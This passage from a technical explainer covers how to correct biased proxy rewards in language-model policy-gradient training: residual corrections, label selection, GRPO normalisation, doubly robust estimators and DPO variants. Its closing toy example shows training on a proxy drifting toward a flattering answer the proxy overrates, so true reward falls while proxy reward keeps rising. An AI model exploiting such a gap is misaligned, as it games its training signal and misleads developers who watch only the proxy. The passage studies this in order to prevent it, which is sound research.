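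Two related methods did no better. The LAX code for continuous control had two serious errors, and once they were fixed, LAX didn't improve on a baseline that ignores the action. The same paper's other experiments, including those on discrete actions, used separate code and aren't affected by these errors. The second method, Stein control variates, was reported to reduce variance by up to six orders of magnitude. Tucker and colleagues got a comparable reduction from a baseline that depends only on the state, because the value function in the original comparison fitted badly.

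There was little to gain from using a critic that sees both the state and the action. The noise in a robot's gradient estimate comes from which states it visits, which action it picks in each state, and everything that happens afterwards. Such a critic can reduce only the noise from the choice of action. With ordinary discounted returns, the noise from what happens afterwards was much larger on the humanoid task. With a common technique that replaces some of the future rewards with predictions, a perfect critic would have helped, but the learned critic gave about as much variance as a learned baseline that ignored the action.

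This negative result doesn't carry over directly to a reward model that reads whole answers. If r is deterministic, nothing random happens after the answer is complete, so the third part vanishes and the proxy can in principle remove all the noise within a prompt. Tucker and colleagues expect such baselines to help where a single action strongly affects the return. The advice on testing does carry over, so a developer should compare the proxy with a well-fitted baseline b(x) and check that any rescaling applies to both the residual and the compensation.

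### Letting the proxy choose the answers

Suppose the expert labels only the answers that the proxy rates above 0.8, since training will reinforce those. Each label replaces the proxy reward, and all other answers keep r̃. In the two-answer example, B gets its true reward of 0 and A keeps 0.6, so the gradient is 0.25 × (0.6 − 0) = 0.15. The labels correct the gradient's sign because the proxy's worst error was to overrate B.

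Expert labels can't correct an underrated answer when the expert labels only high-rated answers. If the proxy gives A −0.2 instead of 0.6, the expert never labels A, and the gradient is 0.25 × (−0.2 − 0) = −0.05. Extending the random-labelling scheme to low-rated answers removes this bias. With a labelling probability of 0.2, A's reward is −0.2 when the expert skips it and −0.2 + 1.2/0.2 = 5.8 when the expert labels it. The average is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 5.8 = 1, which is A's true reward.

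Discarding answers causes a different problem. Suppose the policy writes two answers, the developer keeps the one with the higher proxy reward, and the expert labels it. A survives only if both answers are A, which happens a quarter of the time. The average estimate over the survivors is 0.25 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0.125. That looks like a harmless shrinkage, but if the expert adds 10 points to every rating, the average becomes

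0.25 × 11 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 10 × (−0.5) = −2.375.

Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the score (the gradient of the log-probability) averages zero over the policy's samples. Among the surviving samples it averages −0.25, so a constant error in the reward changes the expected gradient, and so does an inaccurate baseline.

Weighting each survivor by its probability under the policy divided by its probability among the survivors can correct for the selection. The weights are 0.5/0.25 = 2 for A and 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 for B, and the weighted average is 2.75 − 2.5 = 0.25 again.

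For free-text answers, this reweighting removes the bias exactly but is close to useless. If the proxy's scores are continuous and a share F of the policy's answers score lower than a given answer, that answer's weight in a best-of-two selection is 1/(2F). An answer near the bottom is rarely selected but gets an enormous weight when it is, and the average squared weight is infinite. It is better to decide on each answer separately, keeping it with a known probability of at least, say, 0.25, so that no weight exceeds 4.

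Some variants of GRPO discard groups in which every answer received the same reward. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses the remaining groups and finds that, for a given prompt, they give a biased estimate of how much better an answer is than average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't remove this bias. But the bias only rescales the plain gradient averaged over prompts, because a group with equal rewards adds zero to the sum, and discarding it changes only the number that divides the sum.

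That argument fails if the developer discards groups with equal *proxy* rewards before buying labels, because the true rewards in such a group may well differ. The policy then gets no signal from the groups where the proxy doesn't separate good answers from bad ones, which is where labels would be most useful. Again, the fix is to keep a random share of these groups and give them more weight.

### Fitting the proxy to the batch it corrects

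The residual correction is too weak if r̃ was trained on the same labels used to correct it. In the extreme case, a large model memorises those labels, so the residuals are zero and only the proxy gradient remains.

To see what partial memorisation does, think of A and B in the two-answer example as two large families of answers, so that memorising one member of a family needn't change the prediction for the others. Suppose fitting removes a fraction φ of the proxy's error on the labelled answers and leaves its predictions elsewhere unchanged. With the compensation term computed on fresh answers, the mean of the estimate is

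∇θJ + φ E[e s].

At φ = 0 this is the true gradient, 0.25. At φ = 0.5 it is 0.0875, and at φ = 1 it is −0.075, the same as if the developer had bought no labels. A falling error on the new labels is therefore weak evidence that the gradient is accurate. The fit does no harm if it improves predictions on all answers. The bias depends on the gap between the proxy's error on the labels it has just learned from and its error on labels it has not seen.

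Tucker and colleagues also note that fitting a baseline to the current batch biases the estimator. The bias is hard to analyse and depends on what limits the fit, such as early stopping or network size. The released code for Stein control variates fits its baseline this way. On the humanoid task, the biased method scored best of the versions they tried, but on the runner task the biased versions were unstable. In one test, they estimated the compensation term from an extra sampled action. This should have reduced the noise but instead lowered performance, which they attribute to the overfitted baseline.

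The simplest fix is to retrain the proxy on a batch only after using that batch to estimate the gradient, as LAX, ABC and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* do, but the proxy is then always one batch behind.

If labels are so scarce that one batch matters, the developer can split it into folds:

1. Divide the labelled answers at random into, say, five folds.
2. For each fold, train a proxy on all earlier labels and the other four folds.
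3. Compute that fold's residuals with this proxy.
4. Compute a compensation term with the same proxy, on answers it hasn't trained on.
5. Add the two terms, and average the results over the folds.

Each proxy is independent of the samples in the fold where it is used, so each of the five estimates is unbiased, and so is their average. Training five large reward models for every update would take a lot of compute. Training five small output layers on one shared network takes much less, but the estimates stay unbiased only if the shared network has not been trained on the batch.

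### Group means and standard deviations

*Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) proves that including an answer's own reward in GRPO's group mean only multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/K, as long as one doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The condition that a baseline must be independent of the answer also allows more elaborate baselines. The one in *Shrinking the Variance* is a compromise between two averages. With only four answers per prompt, the prompt's average reward is noisy, while the average over the whole batch is steady but ignores how hard the prompt is. The method uses

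(1 − λ) × (average over the prompt's other answers) + λ × (average over the other prompts),

with λ close to v/(s + v), where v is the noise in the prompt's average and s is the true variation between prompts. If both are 0.05, the two averages get about equal weight. The paper also estimates λ for each prompt from the other prompts' rewards alone, since a λ that depended on the answer's own reward would break the condition. A developer with a proxy could add a third ingredient, the average of r̃ over the prompt's other answers, without breaking it either.

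Dividing by the group's standard deviation does more than rescale the gradient. Jung points out that the divisor is a nonlinear function of all K rewards, so an answer's score no longer separates from the other answers' rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, a prompt that the policy solves with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)) and an expected update of ∇θp/√(p(1 − p)). A prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time gets a weight of about 10, compared with 2 for one that it solves half the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this update as the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. In this limit, the policy is trained to maximize the average of that function over prompts instead of the average success rate.

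With graded rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation can reverse the sign of the expected update. Suppose three equally common prompts share the parameter of the two-answer example, and each group contains two sampled answers. A is better than B by 0.9 on the first prompt, and B is better than A by 0.1 on the other two. The true gradient is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1)/3 = +0.058. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the reward difference, so a difference of 0.1 counts as much as one of 0.9. The expected update becomes 0.25 × (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.083.

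*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) measured a related shift in language models with 9 billion parameters. The reward included a bonus for diverse answers, so the policy settled on a mixture of two answers. In groups of four, the standard deviation should shift the probability where the policy settles from 0.875 to 0.686, and the trained model ended at 0.695.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes dropping both this division and GRPO's division of each answer's contribution by the answer's length. Dividing by length gives a long wrong answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so the policy learns to write longer wrong answers. In the paper's experiments, the incorrect answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model became much shorter when it was trained without either division. The paper also found the division by length in all five open-source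 implementations it examined of PPO, another popular algorithm, so a developer who uses one of them gets a biased gradient even if the rewards have been carefully corrected.

### Mixing true and proxy rewards in one group

When labels cover only some of a group's answers, the easy course is to use r where it is available and r̃ elsewhere. If each answer has a probability p of getting a label, its average reward is p r + (1 − p) r̃, and the expected gradient is

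∇θJ + (1 − p) E[e s].

Labelling a tenth of the answers removes only a tenth of the bias. In the two-answer example the gradient is then −0.0425, and it turns positive only when the expert labels more than 23% of the answers. Dividing the residuals by p, as the random-labelling scheme does, removes the bias at any labelling rate.

A constant offset between the proxy and the true reward can also bias the estimate when the two are mixed. The proxy that rates A at 11 and B at 10 gives the exact gradient when used alone, and the expert's labels alone would also be unbiased. But if the expert labels only the answers that the proxy rates above 10.5, A's reward drops to 1 while B keeps its 10, and the gradient becomes 0.25 × (1 − 10) = −2.25. If the answers to label are chosen at random, the offset adds noise but no bias.

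Correct rewards can also go wrong inside GRPO. Take the random-labelling scheme with p = 0.1, which gives these corrected rewards in the two-answer example:

| Answer | Unlabelled (90%) | Labelled (10%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| B | 0.9 | −8.1 |

The averages are 1 for A and 0 for B, so the plain gradient is right. With groups of two and no division by the standard deviation, the expected gradient is 0.125, half the true one, which matches the factor 1 − 1/K. If we do divide by the standard deviation, only the winner of each pair matters. When a group contains one A and one B, B wins if neither has a label, which happens 81% of the time, and A wins otherwise. The expected update is therefore 0.25 × (0.19 − 0.81) = −0.155.

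The scheme depends on rare, large corrections to outweigh many small errors, and dividing by a group's standard deviation shrinks those corrections. For a single prompt, the problem fades when groups are very large, because they all have nearly the same standard deviation. With groups of 8 or 16 answers and a small labeling probability p, many groups contain no label, so the problem remains. To keep the update size steady, a developer can instead divide by a standard deviation from earlier batches, which is fixed for the current batch and so changes only the step size.

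### Adding the proxy to the reward

Some developers add the proxy to the true reward and train on r + λr̃, hoping that a denser or smoother signal will speed up learning. The estimator is then unbiased for the gradient of this combined reward, not of the true reward. Its mean is ∇θJ + λ∇θE[r̃], which in the two-answer example is 0.25 − 0.075λ. The policy still ends at A if λ is below 3.33, but ends at B if λ is above it. With many possible answers, even a small λ can change which one has the highest combined reward, if another answer has nearly the same true reward as the best one and a much higher proxy reward.

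Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one kind of added reward does leave the best policy unchanged. They called it potential-based shaping. Let hₜ be the prompt and the first t tokens of the answer, and let Φ(hₜ) be any function of them, such as a model's guess at how well the answer is going. At each token the learner receives the extra reward Φ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ). Over an answer of T tokens the intermediate values cancel, and the extra rewards add up to

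Φ(h_T) − Φ(h₀).

Since h₀ is the prompt, Φ(h₀) acts like a baseline b(x). The other term, the value of Φ once the answer is complete, is harmless only if it is the same for every possible answer to the prompt, for example zero. Suppose Φ is 0.5 at the prompt and 0.8 halfway through. If it is 0 at the end, the two extra rewards are +0.3 and −0.8, which add up to −0.5 for every answer. If the developer instead leaves the proxy's final rating of 0.9 in place, they add up to 0.9 − 0.5. For each answer the sum is then r̃(x, y) minus a constant, which is the same as adding the proxy with λ = 1.

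The condition is easy to break when a token limit cuts answers off. A cut-off answer still ends the episode, so its final potential must be zero too. Otherwise the policy can collect extra reward by reaching the limit when the potential is high. Bonuses for partial progress that don't cancel in this way change the objective and therefore what the policy learns.

When training uses the observed reward of the whole answer, potential-based shaping only adds a baseline that depends on the text so far, because the remaining reward after token t is r − Φ(hₜ). This baseline can reduce variance, but all of the information about which answer is better still comes from r.

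### Blending on purpose

A small bias may be worth accepting if it removes a lot of noise. Let one gradient estimate use n true-reward labels and have variance v/n. Let another use only the proxy, on so many answers that its variance is negligible, and let b be the length of its bias. A blend with weight w on the proxy has an expected squared error of

(1 − w)² v/n + w² b²,

which is smallest at

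w* = (v/n) / (v/n + b²).

If v/n is 0.04 and b² is 0.01, the best weight on the proxy is 0.8. The blend's squared error is then 0.008, compared with 0.04 for the labels alone and 0.01 for the proxy alone. With a hundred times as many labels, v/n is 0.0004, the best weight is about 0.04, and the error is 0.000385, less than 4% below the error from the labels alone.

The natural alternative to blending is the residual-corrected estimator, which multiplies v/n by 1 − ρ² when proxy scores are unlimited. In the first case, blending multiplies v/n by 0.2, so the residual-corrected estimator does better only if ρ is above 0.89, well above the values found in the evaluation studies. In the second case, it does better whenever ρ is above about 0.2. Blending therefore suits a developer with very few labels and a proxy with a small bias.

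The formula gives the proxy too much weight for two reasons. First, it is based on the error in a single update, but training takes many. Noise in successive updates partly averages out, while the bias tends to push in the same direction each time. If the gradient changes little over 100 updates, the labels from all of them count together, and the appropriate weight is closer to 0.04 than to 0.8. Second, the developer has to know b. The expected squared distance between the two estimates is v/n + b², so subtracting v/n from the measured squared distance gives an estimate of b², but in the first case four fifths of the expected squared distance is noise.

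One can also combine the two methods by multiplying the residual term by 1 − w and leaving the compensation term unchanged. The resulting estimate has mean ∇θJ + w E[e s]. A proxy that has memorised a fraction w of its errors gives the same mean, so overfitting in effect blends the two methods unintentionally.

#### Interpolated policy gradients

Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2017), in *Interpolated Policy Gradient*, made this trade-off explicit for robot control. Their estimator gives weight 1 − ν to the ordinary policy gradient and weight ν to the gradient through a learned critic, with or without Q-Prop's residual correction. They prove that the error due to the critic's inaccuracy is at most proportional to ν, while the variance of the ordinary gradient term falls as (1 − ν)². Two earlier algorithms had mixed these kinds of update without bounding the resulting error.

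The table shows the highest average test reward in the first 10,000 episodes, averaged over three random seeds. All the methods used data from the current policy.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO (no critic gradient) | 2,889 | 1,520 | 1,487 | 615 |
| Q-Prop | 4,178 | 3,374 | 2,832 | 1,423 |
| ν = 0.2 | 3,356 | 4,237 | 3,047 | 1,231 |
| ν = 0.2 with correction | 4,216 | 3,943 | 1,896 | 1,651 |
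| ν = 1 (critic gradient only) | 2,962 | 3,469 | 2,704 | 1,571 |

Gu and colleagues report that ν = 0.2 consistently beat Q-Prop and TRPO. Both versions of the blend beat TRPO on every robot. The evidence that the blend beats Q-Prop is weaker, because each version lost to Q-Prop on at least one robot, and the blend wins on every robot only if the better version is picked for each. Tucker and colleagues also found that the released code for this method has the same uneven normalisation as Q-Prop's, so the actual weight on the critic differed from the stated ν, and Q-Prop wasn't a truly unbiased comparison. The experiments support the idea that some bias can help, but they don't establish a good value for the weight.

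#### A proxy that keeps improving

With a fixed proxy, more labels always argue for less weight on it. Benslimane, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback*, study a case where the opposite happens. A system repeatedly makes a decision, such as choosing a route through a network, and sees only the total cost of the route it took. The policy draws a random prediction of the cost of every road and takes the route that is cheapest under that prediction. A second model learns the average cost of each road from all the feedback so far. The blended gradient is

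α × (gradient from the observed cost) + (1 − α) × (gradient from the learned cost model).

The second model is the proxy. Road costs don't depend on the policy choosing the routes, so the model's target is fixed and every new observation brings the model closer to it. Under the paper's assumptions, the bias adds a term to the convergence bound that is proportional to (1 − α)² and shrinks roughly as 1/T after T decisions. The ordinary optimisation term shrinks only as 1/√T. The best α therefore moves towards zero, where all the weight is on the proxy.

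The formula for w* leads to the same conclusion when b can change. If each update uses the same number of labels, v/n stays at 0.04. If the proxy also learns from all earlier labels and b² falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, w* rises from 0.8 to 0.998.

The experiments measured regret, the total cost in excess of the best possible decisions. The table gives averages over 30 runs, in thousands.

| Task | Observed cost only | Blend | Cost model only |
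| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing 2 of 15 items | 400 | 168 | 199 |
| Shortest path | 1,810 | 1,500 | 1,580 |
| Pricing | 85.5 | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| Energy scheduling | 160,000 | 38,500 | 35,000 |

Using the learned model helped on all four tasks. It is less clear whether the unbiased part added anything, because the gaps between the last two columns are about the size of the standard errors or smaller. When the system could observe the cost of each component it had chosen, the cost model alone had the lower average regret on every task. Benslimane and colleagues also decayed α during training and rescaled the two gradients separately, and their theorems don't cover either change.

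The theorems assume that the second model can represent the true average costs and that the policy's decisions reveal every relevant cost. Both assumptions are plausible when each road has a linear cost. A reward model for free text, however, has to predict an expert's judgement of answers that keep changing, and no finite set of labels covers them all. Its bias may fall as labels accumulate and then level off, and after that each additional label is a reason to put less weight on the proxy.

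## Logged answers and preference comparisons

The residual correction needs labels on the current policy's own answers, so a label collected for one update is out of date by the next. That is wasteful if the label took an expert an hour. A developer can keep using labels on an older policy's answers by weighting each residual.

### Reweighting old answers

Write μ(y|x) for the probability that the older policy gave answer y, and π for the current policy. If π gives an answer five times as often as μ did, each logged copy should count five times. The importance ratio w = π/μ does this exactly:

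Eμ[w r] = Σ μ (π/μ) r = Σ π r = J.

The doubly robust estimate applies the ratio only to the residuals:

Ĵ = Eπ[r̃] + (1/n) Σ w (r − r̃).

The first term is the average proxy reward under the current policy, which requires no labels. The sum runs over the n labelled answers in the log. The sum's expected value is Eπ[r − r̃], so the whole estimate has expected value J.

To get the gradient, we differentiate with respect to θ. The labels, the proxy and μ are fixed, so only π changes, and ∇θw = ∇θπ/μ = w s. The result is

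ĝ = ∇θEπ[r̃] + (1/n) Σ w (r − r̃) s.

If μ is the current policy, every ratio is 1 and this is the on-policy correction with c = 1. *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (2019) uses the same step for agents that act many times, and the estimate and its gradient remain unbiased. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2021) shows that several older gradient estimators are special cases with some parts set to zero.

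In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) introduced the estimate to policy learning. They credit its form to 1976 work on regression by Cassel and colleagues. In their examples, a website or hospital records the outcome of the advert or treatment it chose, but not the outcomes of the alternatives.

### Two chances to be right

A developer who saved each answer's probability when the old policy wrote it knows w exactly. But the answers may come from an unknown mixture of models, or the log may omit the sampling temperature, and then the developer has to work with an estimate μ̂. The mean of the doubly robust estimate becomes

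J + Eπ[(1 − μ/μ̂) e].

The bias is the average product of two errors, one in the probabilities and one in the proxy. It is zero if either error is zero, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. The errors are multiplied answer by answer, so the bias is also zero if the probabilities are right for some answers and the proxy is right for all the others. In the gradient, the bias is Eπ[(1 − μ/μ̂) e s].

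Suppose the older policy in the two-answer example gave A 10% of the time, but the developer believes it was 20%. The true gradient is still 0.25.

| Estimator | Mean with correct ratios | Mean with wrong ratios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy alone (0.6, 0.9) | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Reweighted labels alone | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Doubly robust, same proxy | 0.25 | 0.228 |
| Doubly robust, perfect proxy | 0.25 | 0.25 |

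When both the proxy and the ratios are wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be less accurate than the proxy alone. A proxy that rates A at −9 and B at −10 gives the exact gradient when used alone, because its offset cancels. The doubly robust estimate, which combines this proxy with the wrong ratios, gives −1.31. The developer should therefore shift the proxy to the expert's scale before combining the two, as with random labelling.

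### What large ratios cost

The table shows how the variance of a single-label gradient estimate grows as the older policy gives A less often. The ratios are correct and the compensation term is exact.

| μ(A) | Ratio for A | Labels alone | Proxy 0.6, 0.9 | Proxy 0.9, 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.051 | 0.0044 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 6.2 | 0.95 | 0.061 |
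| 0.001 | 500 | 62 | 9.9 | 0.62 |

In the last row, 1,000 logged labels have a 37% chance of containing no A. A better proxy lowers the variance in every row but doesn't stop it from growing. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) prove a matching bound for the estimate of J, in which the largest ratio multiplies the proxy's mean squared error. If μ(A) is zero, the log can never contain A, so no weight can help.

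For text, the ratio is the product of the ratios for each token. If the current policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 2% more likely than the old policy did, the ratio for the answer is about 52. If each token is 5% more likely, the ratio is about 17,000.

The usual remedy is to clip the ratio at some maximum. Clipping deliberately introduces an error in w, so the bias it causes is again multiplied by the proxy error. With μ(A) = 0.001 and a maximum of 20, the reweighted labels alone give an average gradient of 0.01, which loses almost all of the signal. With the proxy that ranks A and B in the wrong order, the doubly robust estimate averages 0.154, and clipping reduces its variance from 9.9 to 0.014. With the better proxy, the average is 0.226.

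Dudík and colleagues tested the method on nine classification datasets. They hid the correct classes, picked one class at random for each example, and revealed only whether that class was right. The doubly robust estimate of a classifier's error rate was at least as accurate as reweighting alone on eight of the datasets and very slightly less accurate on the ninth. The gains were larger for training classifiers. On a set of handwritten digits, one learning method had an error rate of 64% with reweighted labels and 9% with doubly robust ones. But these problems are much easier than free text because they have at most 26 possible actions, all with known and equal probabilities, so no ratio exceeds 26.

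### From scores to comparisons

Many logs contain no scores, only a person's choice between two answers, y₁ and y₂. Let Z be 1 if the person chose y₁ and 0 otherwise, and let g(x, y₁, y₂) be the probability that Z = 1. We observe neither r nor g, only Z, which is a single noisy draw with mean g.

The proxy is then a predicted probability ĝ, and the residual is Z − ĝ. If 70% of people prefer y₁ and ĝ is 0.7, the residual is +0.3 for 70% of the votes and −0.7 for the rest, which averages to zero. Its variance is still 0.21, so even a perfect proxy leaves some noise. Working with probabilities avoids the infinite values that would arise on the reward scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference is the logarithm of g/(1 − g), which is infinite when a single vote of 0 or 1 is used for g.

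Votes can be used to maximise the policy's win rate against the reference policy. An answer's reward is then its average win rate against reference answers, and one vote against a randomly drawn reference answer is an unbiased, noisy label of that reward. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the answer with the highest win rate also has the highest r. The gradient still differs from the gradient for maximising r, because a win counts the same whether the margin is large or small.

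The other way is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that the policy with the best average reward, after a KL penalty of weight β, satisfies

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels in a comparison. The reward difference between the two answers is therefore the margin

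m = β [log(π(y₁|x)/πref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/πref(y₂|x))],

and DPO minimises −log σ(m) if y₁ won and −log σ(−m) if y₂ won.

Three papers apply the correction to such data. The first combines a few human votes with many from an AI judge. The other two mainly guard against a misspecified model and don't need a second set of cheap labels.

### Human votes and a cheap judge

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* starts from N pairs of answers with a judge's votes Ẑ and a smaller number n with human votes Z. The judge also votes on the n human pairs. Debiased DPO (DDPO) uses the loss

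The corrected DPO loss is the average loss with the predicted preference labels Ẑ over the N pairs, minus a correction term. The correction is the average, over the n pairs with true labels Z, of w × [loss with Ẑ − loss with Z].

The two possible DPO losses for a pair differ by m, so the correction for one human-labelled pair is −w(Z − Ẑ)m. This correction adds w(Z − Ẑ)β(s₁ − s₂) to the descent direction, which is a residual times a difference of scores, scaled by wβ.

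Here w compares the policy that wrote the judge's pairs with the one that wrote the human pairs, and is a product of two ratios because each pair has two answers. The policy in training doesn't appear in it, so w doesn't grow as training proceeds, and it equals 1 if both sets of pairs came from the same model. In return, DDPO assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the policy class can represent the true reward. Under these and some technical assumptions, the paper bounds the loss in average reward, up to constants, by

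√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in w),

where v measures the complexity of the policy class and ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. At ν = 0.1, the second term is as small as it would be with ten times as many human votes and no judge.

The companion method, DIPO, maximises the win rate and doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the judge's win rate for fresh answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled pairs, reweighted to match the current policy. The bias from the reweighting ratios and the judge then depends only on the product of their errors. But the weights include the policy being trained, so they can grow, and the implementation clips them.

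The main experiments simulate the judge by flipping 40% of the true votes at random, then restore the true vote for 20% of the pairs. The table gives win rates in percent. Where the paper varies the sampling temperature, the table uses the results at 0.1. "Mixed" means ordinary training on all the votes as if they were equally reliable. Opponents and evaluators differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

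| Method and task | Mixed | Corrected | All votes true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPO, film reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| DDPO, summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| DDPO, dialogue | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| DDPO, dialogue, real AI judge | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |
| DIPO, film reviews | 79.9 | 87.4 | 96.4 |
| DIPO, summaries | 66.2 | 71.7 | 85.3 |
| DIPO, dialogue | 57.2 | 60.3 | 64.8 |
| DIPO, summaries, real AI judge | 77.6 | 79.0 | 84.3 |

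The correction helped in every row. However, random flips are a mild error because they weaken every preference without reversing any. In the two rows with a real judge, a second language model stood in for the human. The correction closed about 60% of the gap for DDPO and 20% for DIPO in those rows.

A more serious gap is that no baseline was trained on the human votes alone, so the experiments don't show that the judge's votes helped. The variance formula gives some reason to doubt that they did. At the start of DPO training, judge votes that are flipped 40% of the time have a correlation of 0.2 with the true votes, so using them could save at most 4% of the human votes. DDPO also subtracts the judge's votes at full weight, which is equivalent to c = 1. If the judge's average covers all the pairs, DDPO's first gradient has about 1.5 times the variance it would have with the human votes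 alone. A smaller weight would avoid this and would be easy to add to the loss.

### Guarding against a wrong model

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, use only human comparisons between answers from the reference policy. Their method, DRPO, estimates the current policy's win rate by averaging ĝ over its fresh answers, paired with the logged ones. It then adds for each vote

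½ [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] (Z − ĝ(x, y₁, y₂)),

with w = π/πref. Suppose the current policy gives y₁ twice as often as the reference policy did and y₂ half as often. If ĝ is 0.6 and the person chose y₁, the correction is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

The preference model ĝ can come from an outside source or be trained on the same votes, if the developer splits the data so that ĝ is never applied to votes it was trained on. The estimate converges to the true win rate if either ĝ or the reference policy's probabilities are correct, provided the ratios are bounded. The bound on the trained policy's remaining shortfall contains the product of the errors in ĝ and in the reference policy. The corresponding bound for a standard method with a separate reward model contains the reward error by itself, and the bound for DPO contains the reference policy's error by itself. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that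 DRPO always does better.

Xu and colleagues checked the double protection on film reviews, where they knew the true win rate was 0.681. They replaced ĝ with random numbers, the reference policy with a model without its fine-tuning, or both. When both were wrong, the error hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons, but it was much smaller when either one was correct.

They then trained policies and had GPT-4o judge the answers. On summaries, where the available reference model didn't match the one that wrote the data, DRPO won 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of DPO. On dialogue, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model beat the standard reward-model method 57% of the time but only matched DPO. DRPO did better with a more general preference model. The training code clips the ratios, so the theory doesn't describe it exactly.

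Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, correct the loss and leave the win rate alone. Their method, VRPO, trains two models on the human votes. The primary model is the usual simple one, such as Bradley–Terry. A more flexible auxiliary model predicts the vote on any pair, and therefore the expected loss. The corrected loss is

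(average loss on the human votes) − (average predicted loss on the same pairs) + (average predicted loss on fresh pairs from πref).

This is a control variate with its compensation term. If πref is the policy that generated the logged pairs, the last two terms cancel on average, however inaccurate the auxiliary model is. They reduce the noise from having votes on only some of the possible pairs.

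Ye and colleagues prove that this lowers the variance in large samples when the primary model is misspecified and the auxiliary model is accurate. There is no such gain when the primary model is correct, because its expected loss gradient at the best parameters is then zero for every pair, so the choice of pairs adds no noise. The remaining noise comes from randomness in the votes, which no auxiliary model can predict.

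On a public dialogue dataset, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's 78% to 81% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. VRPO used hinge loss for stability, but DPO with hinge loss did worse than ordinary DPO, so the loss function alone doesn't explain the gain. Improvements on summaries were modest. When VRPO was used to train a separate reward model, the resulting policy won 48% to 64% of comparisons with the standard method.

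The variance theory may not explain the whole dialogue result either. The theory predicts a tie on film reviews when the primary model is correct, but VRPO beat DPO there too. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO had fitted the preferences poorly. The dialogue evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, is also a proxy with errors. In one of the paper's sample dialogues, VRPO's answer is several times longer than DPO's and wrongly gives "meta" as the Greek word for metamorphosis, but GPT-4o-mini preferred it for the added background.

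## How proxy error changes the course of training

Each update changes the policy, which changes both the true gradient and the proxy's bias at the next update. A bias that does little damage in the first hundred steps can later reverse the direction of learning, and some biases speed learning up.

### One step along the proxy gradient

Suppose a developer trains on the proxy alone. The expected gradient is ∇J + bias, where the bias is the covariance between the proxy error and the score. For a small step of size η in that direction, the true reward changes by about

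η ∇J · (∇J + bias) = η (‖∇J‖² + ∇J · bias).

The first term is never negative. The second is negative when the bias points against the true gradient, and the true reward then rises only if the first term is larger in magnitude. As the policy improves, ∇J gets shorter. If its length halves and the bias stays the same, the first term falls to a quarter of its size but the second falls only to a half. The second term can eventually become larger in magnitude than the first, and the true reward then starts to fall even though the proxy is no worse than before.

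### Three answers

In a simple example, a softmax policy chooses among three answers and has a separate parameter for each. The bad answer has a true reward and a proxy reward of 0, and the good answer has 1 for both. The flattering answer has a true reward of 0.2 but a proxy reward of 1.2. The gradient for each answer's parameter is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward.

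| | Bad | Good | Flattering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Early probability | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Early true gradient | −0.216 | 0.224 | −0.008 |
| Early proxy gradient | −0.246 | 0.207 | 0.040 |
| Later probability | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Later true gradient | −0.008 | 0.134 | −0.126 |
| Later proxy gradient | −0.010 | −0.024 | 0.034 |

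The dot product of the two gradients gives the change in true reward per unit step. In the early state it is +0.099, almost all of it from making the bad answer rarer and the good one more common, which raises both rewards. In the later state the bad answer has nearly gone, and the main remaining choice is between the good answer and the flattering one, which the two rewards rank in opposite order. There ‖∇J‖² is 0.034 and the bias term is −0.041, so the true reward falls by 0.007 per unit step.

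If the policy follows the proxy gradient from the early state in very small steps, the true reward rises from 0.36 to a peak of about 0.97, where the flattering answer still has a probability below 3%. The flattering answer then becomes more likely relative to the good answer, slowly at first, and the policy passes close to the later state, where the true reward is 0.83. By the end, the policy gives almost only the flattering answer, and the true reward is 0.2. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees no sign that the true reward has started to fall.

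### The same example with the residual correction

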